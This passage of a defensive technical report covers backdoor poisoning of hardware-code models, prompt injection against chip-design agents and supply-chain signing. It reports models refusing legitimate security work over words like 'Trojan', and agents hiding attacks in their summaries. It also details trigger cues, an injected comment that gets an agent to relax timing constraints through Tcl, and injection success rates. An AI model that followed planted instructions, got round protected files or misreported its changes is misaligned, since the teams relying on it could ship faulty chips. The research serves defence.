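Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples contain the task without German, and so they shift the credit to the name. The model predicts that a fraction L of the hidden behaviour will appear when a request contains the cue:

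L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

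The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in lists of numbers. The researchers also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The classifier then called 9.8% of other digits with the patch a 7. That rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch.

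Clarke and colleagues didn't test Verilog, but a Verilog collection provides the same conditions. In RTL-Breaker, the 95 clean memory designs closely match the poisoned ones but lack the cue. A team might train a small model on a suspect batch of files as a test, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the batch to its main training collection.

The researchers used only an image classifier and two language models of about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller language model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, so diluting them with clean data isn't always necessary.

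When the researchers removed the names from every example, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tried, which suggests a partial defence. A Verilog team could do something similar by giving every module and signal a neutral name before training. This might remove two of RTL-Breaker's five kinds of cue, though it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, as deleting comments did. Renaming couldn't remove a cue like "negedge", because the circuit needs it.

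### Repairing a suspect model

A company that downloads a finished model never sees its training data, and a signature on the file doesn't show that the data are trustworthy. In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), who also worked on SafeTune, try to repair such a model with a small set of RTL that the company trusts.

1. The company fine-tunes a small clean model, called the teacher, on the trusted examples and then freezes it. The researchers used 5,000 examples.
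2. It adds a small set of adjustable weights, called an adapter, to the suspect model, called the student. The student's original weights stay fixed.
3. It runs both models on trusted examples and adjusts the adapter to reduce a combined loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the desired behaviour.
4. It discards the teacher and uses the repaired student.

The combined loss is

L = αL_CE + βL_KD + γL_FA

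Each part covers only the RTL in an example, not the request. L_CE, the cross-entropy loss, is high when the student gives a low probability to the next token of the trusted RTL (a token is a word or part of a word):

L_CE = −Σₜ log P_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t and P_S is the student's probability. L_KD, the knowledge distillation loss, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

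L_KD = τ² × the average over t of KL(P_T ‖ P_S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The temperature τ, set to 2, evens out both sets so that unlikely tokens count for more. L_FA, the feature alignment loss, compares the models' internal states just before they choose a token:

L_FA = the average over t of ‖h_S − W·h_T‖²

where h_S and h_T are the states of the student and the teacher, and W is a matrix that converts the teacher's state to the student's size. The researchers set α to 1, β to 0.9 and γ to 0.03.

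Researchers poisoned four models, repaired them using teacher models of different sizes, and measured the results on two sets of 100 requests drawn from the OriGen and RTL++ collections.

| Suspect model and its VerilogEval score before poisoning | Teacher's parameters | VerilogEval score | Attack success rate, OriGen | Attack success rate, RTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 32% | No repair | 19% | 91% | 91% |
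| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 billion | 46% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 billion | 39% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.5 billion | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 42% | No repair | 18% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3 billion | 44% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.5 billion | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| CodeV-R1, 57% | No repair | 29% | 68% | 68% |
| CodeV-R1 | 3 billion | 31% | 16% | 16% |
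| CodeV-R1 | 1.5 billion | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| CodeLlama-13B, 36% | No repair | 21% | 93% | 93% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3 billion | 40% | 18% | 14% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 1.5 billion | 38% | 23% | 16% |

The repair sharply reduced attacks on every model, but it did not restore the performance of the best one, CodeV-R1, which scored 57% before the poisoning and only 31% after its most successful repair. After repair with the smallest teacher, it scored lower than it had while poisoned. A weak teacher can apparently limit a strong student, which is a serious drawback for a company that wants to use the most capable model available.

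Ordinary fine-tuning on the trusted examples (L_CE) accounted for most of the drop in attack success. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it cut the attack success rate from 91% to 30%. Adding L_KD brought the rate to 19%, and adding L_FA brought it to 16%. The teacher made more difference to the benchmark score, which rose from 31% with L_CE alone to 40% with L_KD and 46% with L_FA as well. A different type of adapter, DoRA, had a 9% attack success rate and a score of 47%. Two older repair methods left attack success rates of 22% and 24%.

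The attack in this study was also easy to detect. Of the 10,000 examples used to poison each model, 8,000 contained Trojans, and the models' benchmark scores fell by 40% or more. A team that ran VerilogEval on such a model would reject it. The researchers describe what triggers the Trojans but no cue in the prompt that makes a model insert them, so the poisoned models may have been adding Trojans in response to many kinds of request. It isn't clear how well the repair would work on a backdoor like RTL-Breaker's, which barely affects the score.

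Another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged which outputs contained Trojans. The researchers don't say how often it flagged code from an unpoisoned model, so some of the remaining attacks may be false positives. They checked one result with a second judge and say its figure of 12% matched the first judge's. But in their results, 12% is the figure for RTL++, and the figure for OriGen is 16%. They also inspected outputs by hand and agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time. Trojans that changed what a circuit computes were the hardest to remove.

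Machine unlearning is a narrower repair that trains a model to do badly on examples it should forget while still doing well on the rest. In the simplest version, training minimises L_retain − λL_forget, where λ sets how hard training pushes the model to forget. In *SALAD*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on a collection that included 835 poisoned designs based on RTL-Breaker, then tried six unlearning methods.

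Before unlearning, the overlap between the model's output and the poisoned designs was 94%. The two most aggressive methods cut it to under 3% in one pass through the data. A clean model that had never seen the poisoned designs scored 74%, because most of a poisoned design is ordinary Verilog, so a model that scores under 3% has probably forgotten much of the language. In a related test on a model that had memorised a different benchmark, one of the two methods reduced the VerilogEval score from 43 to 0 after three passes. A gentler method, SimNPO, brought the overlap on the poisoned designs to 72%, close to the clean model's.

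Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, write that methods like SimNPO can "surgically scrub" backdoors from a model. All three worked on both RTL-Breaker and SALAD. The SALAD experiment doesn't support that claim, because Wang and colleagues measured whether the model could recite the poisoned designs, not whether it still responded to the cue. Unlearning also needs a list of the poisoned examples, so a team could use it after learning that a particular repository was malicious, but not against an attack that nobody has noticed.

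### Removing the cue from the request

A backdoor does nothing without its cue, so a team can reword requests instead of changing the model. Rewording was by far the more effective of SafeTune's two parts, but it works badly against cues with a natural meaning. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword requests from VerilogEval, attacks with the cue "security" still succeeded about half the time. They suggest that GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and that the backdoor can respond to those words too.

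Semantic consensus decoding distinguishes two kinds of wording in a prompt. In "Design a security 8-bit synchronous counter with clean code", the words "8-bit", "synchronous" and "counter" determine what the circuit does, while "security" and "clean code" express preferences that no test checks. The method's developers argue that attackers will put the cues that trigger a backdoor among the preferences. A cue that changed the required behaviour might cause the code to fail its tests, and an attacker can't easily find a requirement rare enough to avoid accidental triggering but common enough for victims to use.

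The method has three steps.

1. A small language model reads the request and extracts only the functional requirements. The researchers trained it on several thousand annotated specifications.
2. The Verilog model processes the full request and the shortened one side by side. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, for each version.
3. The software blends the two sets of scores and uses the result to choose the next token.

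The blend is

ℓ_SCD = ℓ_key + w(D) × (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)

where ℓ_full and ℓ_key are the scores from the full and the shortened request. The weight w depends on D, the typical difference between the two sets across all V tokens in the vocabulary:

w(D) = e^(−βD), with D = √((1/V) × Σᵢ(ℓ_full,ᵢ − ℓ_key,ᵢ)²)

The default value of β is 1.5. If the two requests lead to nearly the same scores (D = 0.1), w is 0.86 and the full request has most of the influence. If a cue in the full request makes the scores very different (D = 2), w is 0.05 and the shortened request has nearly all the influence.

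This cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.2% on VerilogEval. On ResBench, a smaller set of more realistic designs, the reported average is 1.4%, but it includes a CodeLlama result that seems to use β = 2.5 instead of the default. With the default setting for all three models, the average is about 2.6%. The method also worked with 1% to 10% of the data poisoned, and on models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

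The defence didn't lower benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues report that CodeLlama scored 44% on VerilogEval with it, against 35% for a clean model. That gain is doubtful because one of the scores behind the 44% average is 47.62%, which no whole number of solved problems out of VerilogEval's 156 can produce. It equals 40 out of 84, so the defended model may have been tested on only some of the problems. The other two models gained 0.2 and 3 percentage points.

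The defence also has trouble when the small model omits a real requirement. The two sets of scores should then diverge, and the formula will favour the version without the requirement. Two Verilog engineers checked 100 of the small model's extractions and judged 80 complete, 17 slightly flawed and 3 seriously wrong.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker can't overcome the defense by making the backdoor stronger. A stronger pull increases D, which shrinks w, so the pull that survives can never exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the pull. But D averages over the whole vocabulary, and a backdoor may need to raise the score of only one token at a time. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size of CodeLlama's, raising one score by 10 gives a D of 0.06 and a w of 0.92, so a pull of 9.2 survives.

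The defence stopped the backdoors in the experiments, so they evidently shifted many scores at once. An attacker who controls only the training data would struggle to create a backdoor that shifts fewer scores, but someone who trains and publishes the whole model might be able to.

The assumption about where cues sit is a bigger weakness, because RTL-Breaker had already used a cue that violates it. Yang and colleagues tested one of RTL-Breaker's styles of cue, a descriptive word in the request. Another style uses the word "negedge", which specifies the clock edge. Because that is a functional requirement, the small model should keep it. The cue would then appear in both versions of the request, the two sets of scores would agree, and the blend would let the malicious code through.

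The same thing would happen with a cue in a module or signal name. Those names are in the module header, the first lines of the code, which list its inputs and outputs. The method gives the Verilog model the same header in both runs. Yang and colleagues assume that headers are clean because an attacker who changed one would break the tests that use it. But the attacker in RTL-Breaker guesses a name that engineers will choose themselves, such as "writefifo", and poisons the training data to match, without changing any header. Even an extreme version of the defence, which ignores the request and works from the header alone, would let this cue through. That version also cut Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 46% to 17%.

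Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cues in functional wording could get past their method. They call it a first line of defence and recommend following it with testbenches, formal verification and Trojan detectors.

### Larger models

All the Verilog experiments here used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the most capable solved 57% of VerilogEval problems before the researchers poisoned the model. The OpenAI models that rewrote part of AMD's next graphics chip are much more capable, and none of these studies shows how easy they would be to poison.

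The available evidence gives no reason to expect larger models to resist poisoning better. Without a defence, Yang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 79% of the time on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% of the time on one with 14 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger ones learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. If the constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found is still enough at greater sizes, attackers will find larger collections easier to poison because they offer more places to plant the same 250 files.

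But commercial models are trained for a long time after they learn from public text, and that may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, the attack slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A more capable model might also recognise suspicious logic in its own code, or it might write a Trojan that is much harder to find. The experiments on small models leave these questions open.

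Customers of a hosted model such as GPT-Synopsys also cannot use most of the defences. Only the developer can screen the training data or repair the model. Semantic consensus decoding needs the scores for every possible token at every step and control over which token comes next, and commercial services rarely offer either. Customers can still reword their requests and check the RTL the model returns.

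## AI agents that operate the design tools

When a model only writes RTL, an engineer decides what to do with the output. An agent writes scripts and runs the design tools itself, so its mistakes can change a design before anyone has looked at them. An attacker also needs less access to exploit an agent. To plant hidden behaviour in a model, an attacker has to influence its training, and a malicious file works only if the program that opens it has a bug. A sentence in a file that an agent reads may be enough to make it do what the attacker wants.

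A language model receives the engineer's request, the developer's rules and the contents of the files it opens as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in text that the model will read.

An agent on a chip design team reads a lot of text from outsiders, including comments in licensed RTL, the vendor's manuals, and any message that a block's code prints to the simulation log. Nvidia warns that coding agents also look for instruction files in a project folder and trust them. A vendor's delivery could include such a file.

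Attackers can also target agents through tool descriptions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool supplies a description of what it does. The agent's software usually copies this description straight into the model's input, so a malicious tool can insert instructions even if the agent never uses it. In chip design, *AutoEDA* (Lu and Pan, 2025) already uses MCP to let agents run the whole flow from RTL to layout, and *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) uses it to connect agents to a proprietary hardware design tool.

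### A hypothetical case: one comment and a slow adder

Suppose a team licenses a block that contains a 32-bit adder, delivered as readable RTL. The chip's clock allows each signal 20 gate delays to arrive. The fast adder described earlier needs about 12, and the simple chain needs 62. The team uses an agent to fix timing failures. According to a comment in the block, worded as a vendor's note to automated tools, nothing uses the sum until several cycles later, so the timing constraints should exempt the adder.

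Real designs contain many such exemptions because some paths never carry a signal that matters in the next cycle, so the request looks routine. If the agent complies, the synthesis software can choose the chain, which is smaller. Simulation and the equivalence check pass, as they do with RTL-Breaker's slow adder. Timing analysis also passes because it now skips the path, and the software that generates factory tests usually skips exempted paths too.

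The finished chip would get a sum wrong only when a carry had to travel many places, as when adding one to the largest number. With random inputs, roughly one sum in a hundred would fail. Engineers would probably notice this on the first chips, but only after paying for the masks. A path that is too slow only when the chip is hot would be harder to catch.

| Step | What happens | What would stop it |
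|---|---|---|
| 1 | The block arrives with the comment in it | A script that strips comments from the agent's copy |
| 2 | The agent opens the block while looking into a timing failure | Permission to read timing reports but not vendors' source code |
| 3 | The model treats the comment as an instruction | Only the model's own resistance |
| 4 | The agent adds the exemption to the constraints file | No permission to write to that file |
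| 5 | The agent sets the exemption from a script inside the running tool instead | A list of permitted commands |
| 6 | The agent reports that timing now passes | An engineer who has to approve every changed constraint |
| 7 | The team runs sign-off | A fixed script that loads only approved constraints |

Step 5 is easy to overlook. Most design tools accept commands in Tcl, a full programming language, so an agent allowed to run any script can relax a constraint without touching the protected file. Stripping comments does nothing about manuals and logs, and some design tools read directives from comments, so those tools need the original file.

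### How often models follow planted text

Step 3 is the hardest to predict. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 45 attacks that used text supplied by tools, mostly tool descriptions. They ran each attack on 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that produced a verdict. The rate depended heavily on the model and was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

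Most of those successes were tool calls directed to the attacker. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in only 12.1% of them, partly because many of the fake tools recorded a call without sending anything.

The frameworks added little protection. None deliberately checked tool descriptions, and in nine of the twelve, the overall attack success rate was between 23% and 26%. The highest rate, 34.4%, was in a framework where the model uses its tools by writing code, much as chip design agents write Tcl. A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

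A model can also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call.

The largest body of evidence on attacks that hide text in files comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding tests, participants hid text in places such as comments and configuration files, and one kind of goal was to make an agent add a backdoor while fixing a bug.

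Contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker seldom can, and the researchers call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that rereads a licensed block on every run gives the attacker repeated attempts, but these are far from independent because the text and the model stay the same.

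Agents that search a store of documents have some accidental protection, because planted text can affect them only if the search finds it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary malicious text never came up in searches of 11 standard collections, but text tuned to match an expected question came up almost every time. When a mailbox held one email with tuned text, GPT-4o leaked login keys in more than 80% of trials, and the defences the researchers tried were not enough to prevent this.

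An attacker who poisons an AI agent's knowledge base has to guess what users will ask. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), seven planted examples, about 0.075% of the collection, gave a vulnerability rate of 0.42 in generated software when the attacker knew the questions in advance. Without that knowledge, the attacker needed one planted example for every entry in the collection to reach the same rate. Questions about a design tool's error messages are fairly predictable, and stolen engineering files would make others easier to guess.

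Simple attacks become less effective over long tasks. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 20-round task with a poisoned tool description. For most models, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero in later rounds, but specially optimised text restored it.

The closest parallel to a licensed block is a third-party software library. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that instructions scattered through a library's source code let an attacker run code through Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when users asked those agents to check the library's security. A chip company that uses an agent to vet a vendor's RTL would be taking a similar risk. Comments on GitHub, a code-hosting site, were enough to hijack three widely used agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

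### Chip design: warnings without a demonstration

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prompt injection attack on an agent running a real chip design flow. The closest work is by Hashmat and colleagues, who attacked Yosys through altered software libraries, with no agent involved. Knechtel and colleagues call prompt injection in agents "a fundamental architectural vulnerability" and support this with a general review. Few outsiders can test the commercial products, so the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that they are safe.

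*HarmChip* (2026) tests whether models will help with attacks on hardware, but only when the user is the attacker. According to Knechtel and colleagues' summary of the results, models refused legitimate security work when the request contained words such as "Trojan", but helped with attacks presented as optimisation or as an engineering change order. The comment about the adder would also look like routine engineering, so training a model to refuse harmful requests would probably not help much.

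In their December 2025 survey, Zang and colleagues list four threats to agents in chip design.

| Threat | How it arises | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware Trojans | A model suggests malicious logic or leaks information through the structure of its code | Analysis of the agent's intent, anomaly detection, cleaning of the code |
| Hallucinations | A model breaks a protocol, writes invalid code or misreads the request | Structured reasoning, feedback from formal verification |
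| Compromised files | Layout rule files are flawed or malicious, or someone injects commands into scripts for the tools | Generation that engineers can audit, reasoning about the rules, checkers that always give the same answer |
| Loss of private data | Training data leak, or designs go to a cloud service | Local models, training across companies without pooling data, added statistical noise |

The list does not include prompt injection by name. The closest entry is script injection, but that concerns the commands that reach a tool, and in the adder case every command is legitimate and only the reason for it is false. Zang and colleagues also want agents to write out their reasoning for each change so that engineers can audit it. That would help with unintentional errors. But a hijacked model may invent a plausible explanation, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, and Claude Sonnet 5's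 behaviour suggests that a model can reason soundly and still act wrongly.

Several agents working together are even harder to follow. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI*, Mike Borza of Synopsys said that simple agents with one task seemed to pose the least risk. He was more concerned about groups of agents that might adapt to each other's answers. He added that model developers have tools that show how a system reached an answer, but users generally don't. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip security company, said that no automated monitor yet existed to restrain an agent that had exceeded its limits.

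In the adder case, one agent could read the comment and summarise it for a second agent that edits the constraints. The second agent would never see the comment, and a record of its inputs would contain only what looked like a colleague's recommendation, with no sign that it came from the vendor.

### Countermeasures and what they cost in speed

William Wang, who runs the chip design agent company ChipAgents, told Semiconductor Engineering that an agent should have the same access as the engineer using it. This would keep an agent out of other people's projects. It wouldn't stop the adder attack, because an engineer who fixes timing can normally edit the constraints.

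A stricter control, least privilege, gives the agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that repairs timing could read the RTL and reports, write to its own folder and start certain tool runs. It could not change constraints, the foundry's rules, cell libraries or tests. Permission checks are almost instant, so the delay comes from writing the permission lists and from jobs that stop overnight because the agent needs something it isn't allowed to use. There is no common way to set this up yet. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 agent systems and found that each had its own conventions for connecting to tools. They treat least privilege across companies as an open problem.

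An isolated workspace is a separate virtual machine that holds a copy of the design and has little or no network access. Nvidia recommends one for fully autonomous agents. A hijacked agent could then damage only the copy and would have difficulty sending it anywhere. The team could also return to a saved checkpoint. Copying a large layout takes minutes, which is short compared with a run that takes hours or days. Losing web search and outside services may slow the agent more than the copying does. If the model runs on someone else's computers, as GPT-Synopsys will, the workspace has to keep one connection open to it. Lu and Pan avoid that by running their own fine-tuned models locally, but a local model may be less capable and need more attempts.

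Isolating the agent would not stop the exemption, because the team wants to copy the agent's work out of the workspace. An engineer has to approve changes to constraints and rules when the work is copied out, and the delay depends on how many changes need approval. Liu, Han and colleagues cite AgenticTCAD, an agent that designs transistors in simulation and met its targets in 4.2 hours and 25 rounds, while human experts took 7.1 days. If an engineer had to approve every round and took an hour each time, the job would take about 29 hours, and the agent would be about six times as fast as the experts instead of 40 times. If only two rounds changed a rule or constraint, the job would take a little over six hours.

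Approval works only if the engineer can tell a bad exemption from a good one. LLM4SDC, a system that writes timing constraints, scored 0.67 for accuracy on false paths, the paths that timing analysis can safely ignore. An engineer who sees accidental errors that often could easily mistake a malicious exemption for one. Engineers could judge exemptions better if they saw the changed lines, the timing with and without the exemption, and the file that prompted the change. A script should collect these, because the agent's summary may leave out what matters. In most of the contest's tests, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message hid it.

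Complete logs, stored where the agents can't alter them, record every file an agent read, every command and its result, and every message between agents. Writing them takes almost no time, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A script can search for particular events, such as a change to a constraint soon after an agent opened a vendor's file. The rest of the log is mainly useful after an attack is discovered, when engineers want to know which other designs the same file has affected.

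Final checks should run from fixed scripts that no agent can edit, in a fresh session, with the approved constraints. In the adder case, timing analysis would find a path of 62 gate delays where the clock allows 20, however the agent had set the exemption. The run adds no time if the team would have done it before tape-out anyway, but a failure at that stage sends the team back to synthesis and layout. Running the same script every night would expose the problem sooner but would use more computers and software licences.

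Fixed scripts can also speed up the rest of the work. Xu and colleagues note that current agents are slow and use many tokens, partly because they have to process long documents describing their skills. They recommend leaving simulation, synthesis and data processing to ordinary scripts and tools, and using agents for tasks such as interpreting a specification or proposing a repair. An agent that never launches synthesis has fewer chances to change the synthesis settings. But a fixed script can only enforce the constraints it receives, so if an engineer has approved the false exemption, the slow adder will pass every time.

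## Signing, provenance and other secure software practices

Before installing a tool, loading a model or accepting an update, a design team can ask who made the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Software companies have dealt with both questions for decades, and Google (2023) proposed using the same methods for AI models.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. The most widely used one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a downloaded tool matches the one on the vendor's website, the team has the file the website describes. But an attacker who controls the website can replace both the file and the hash.

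Digital signatures deal with this problem. The vendor creates a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. It computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key could have made it. The customer needs to obtain the right public key only once to check every later update.

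A language model usually arrives as a folder containing several large weight files and some small ones, such as the settings and the table that splits text into tokens. An edit to a small file can change the model's output too, so a signature has to cover the whole folder:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
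4. The customer's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A server can hash that in about ten seconds, and the hashes of ten files take up only 320 bytes.

A dataset may contain millions of files, which makes a plain list unwieldy. The publisher can instead hash the hashes in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. For four files with hashes h₁ to h₄,

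root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The publisher signs the root. To check that one file belongs to a dataset of a million files, a customer needs only about 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces free software for signing models of any format or size. Staff from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer worked on it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) extends the method to datasets. According to HiddenLayer, Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the signing format.

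The software works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign without guarding a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, which expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The customer then checks that the model was signed under the identity they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. This check matters because an attacker can use their own name to put a valid signature on a malicious model.

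Signed models would have offered more assurance than unsigned ones after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An intruder who changed a signed model there could not have produced a new signature without also taking over the publisher's identity.

The code that checks signatures can also have flaws. Anthropic's researchers used AI to review the code of Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, and found a flaw in its update process that could let the block run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

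Users of a hosted model such as GPT-Synopsys receive no file to hash. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated it. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights, and the customer checks each proof against it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, for a model with 400 billion parameters, checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally. Proving one reply in a hundred, chosen at random, would still add roughly 70% to the computing required. The proofs would reveal if a provider switched models, but not if the model already had a backdoor when the provider made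 the commitment.

### How a file was built

The SolarWinds intruders added their malware while the company was building its update. SolarWinds then signed the update, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. Build provenance covers the build stage by recording which source code, scripts and computer produced a file.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification that the OpenSSF maintains, grades this record. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build* track.

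| Level | What the software maker does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Supplies a record of how it built the file | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build service, which signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Uses a hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

At level 1, anyone could write a false record. At level 2, the build service signs the record, so an attacker who controls one developer's laptop can't forge it. Level 3 also separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build scripts. Level 3 is aimed at attacks like the one on SolarWinds, although intruders who control the build service could still succeed.

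Another defence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many programs don't build reproducibly, because compilers record details such as the time and the folder name. Once developers remove those differences, several organisations can compile the source separately and compare hashes. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt all their computers in the same way.

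A design house can do this with Yosys but not with a commercial synthesis tool, because it doesn't have the source. It can still compare the hash of the commercial tool's installer with the hashes that other customers got. That would expose a copy made for one victim, which a vendor under government pressure might ship.

Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack, since everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file. In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a test for that case, called diverse double-compiling, which requires the suspect compiler's source code and an unrelated compiler.

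1. The team confirms that A, given S, produces an exact copy of A.
2. It compiles S with T and gets compiler B. B's bytes differ from A's because T writes machine code in its own way, but B should do the same job as an honest A.
3. It compiles S with B and gets compiler C.
4. It compares C with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B both follow the instructions in S, so they produce the same file from it and C is identical to A. If A were Thompson's compiler, it would contain alterations that C lacks. The test misses them only if T carries the same alterations, which is unlikely if different people wrote T. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code.

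Yosys is written mainly in C++, so a design house could apply the same idea with less work. It could compile Yosys with two unrelated compilers, run both copies on the same RTL and compare the netlists. If one compiler had altered Yosys to insert a Trojan, the Trojan should appear in only one netlist.

### A signed model with one poisoned source

*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who replaces a model from a publisher who trains one on poisoned data. Signing deals with the first problem, but the second is harder to deal with.

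Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a general code model to write RTL, using 12,000 examples from 400 public repositories. It signs the model and supplies a complete record of the base model, the training script and the hash of every example. An attacker owns one of the repositories and has planted 120 examples that pair the word "security" with a Trojan. Those examples make up 1% of the data, which was enough to create a working backdoor in Yang and colleagues' tests.

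| Control | What it would catch | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model | A swap or edit after the publisher signed | No fault found, since the files are genuine |
| Record of the training run | An undeclared base model, script or dataset | No fault found, since the record is accurate |
| Hashes of the training files | A file that changed after the publisher collected it | No fault found, since the poisoned files haven't changed |
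| Record of changes in each repository | A change that bypassed the owner's rules | No fault found, since the owner made the change |
| Access control at the publisher | Someone adding examples without permission | No fault found, since the examples came in by the normal route |
| Screening of the examples | Trojans that resemble known ones | Uncertain |
| Search of the record after a warning | Every model trained on the named repository | Finds the model |

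The fourth row follows from the rules of SLSA's Source track, which covers how people change source code. According to SLSA, the repository's owner alone decides how changes happen and what the software is for. These rules protect an honest owner from intruders, but a malicious owner can follow all of them.

Once someone exposes the attacker, the design house can search its provenance records for the repository's name, find the affected model and list all the RTL that model has written since the design house adopted it. Without a record, every model from that publisher would be suspect. The record would also provide the list of poisoned examples needed for machine unlearning, or let the publisher retrain the model without them. But this depends on a warning, which might come only after tape-out.

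A publisher can use the record earlier by limiting how many examples it takes from one owner. With a limit of 20, the attacker would need six accounts to plant the same 120 examples, which would be inconvenient but not difficult. Accepting only established authors would be stricter, but it would shrink the already scarce supply of good Verilog.

The case also assumes that the record is complete. A customer usually can't confirm this by repeating the training, even with all the data. The many processors used in training add up numbers in an order that varies between runs, so rounding errors leave two runs with slightly different weights. A publisher who left the poisoned repository out of the list would be hard to catch.

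### Who may change the training data

Access control is more useful when a company trains on its own files. The company can let engineers add examples but not alter or delete old ones, and can require a second person to approve each batch. If the system stores a hash of every version of the dataset, a team can also identify exactly which data a given model was trained on.

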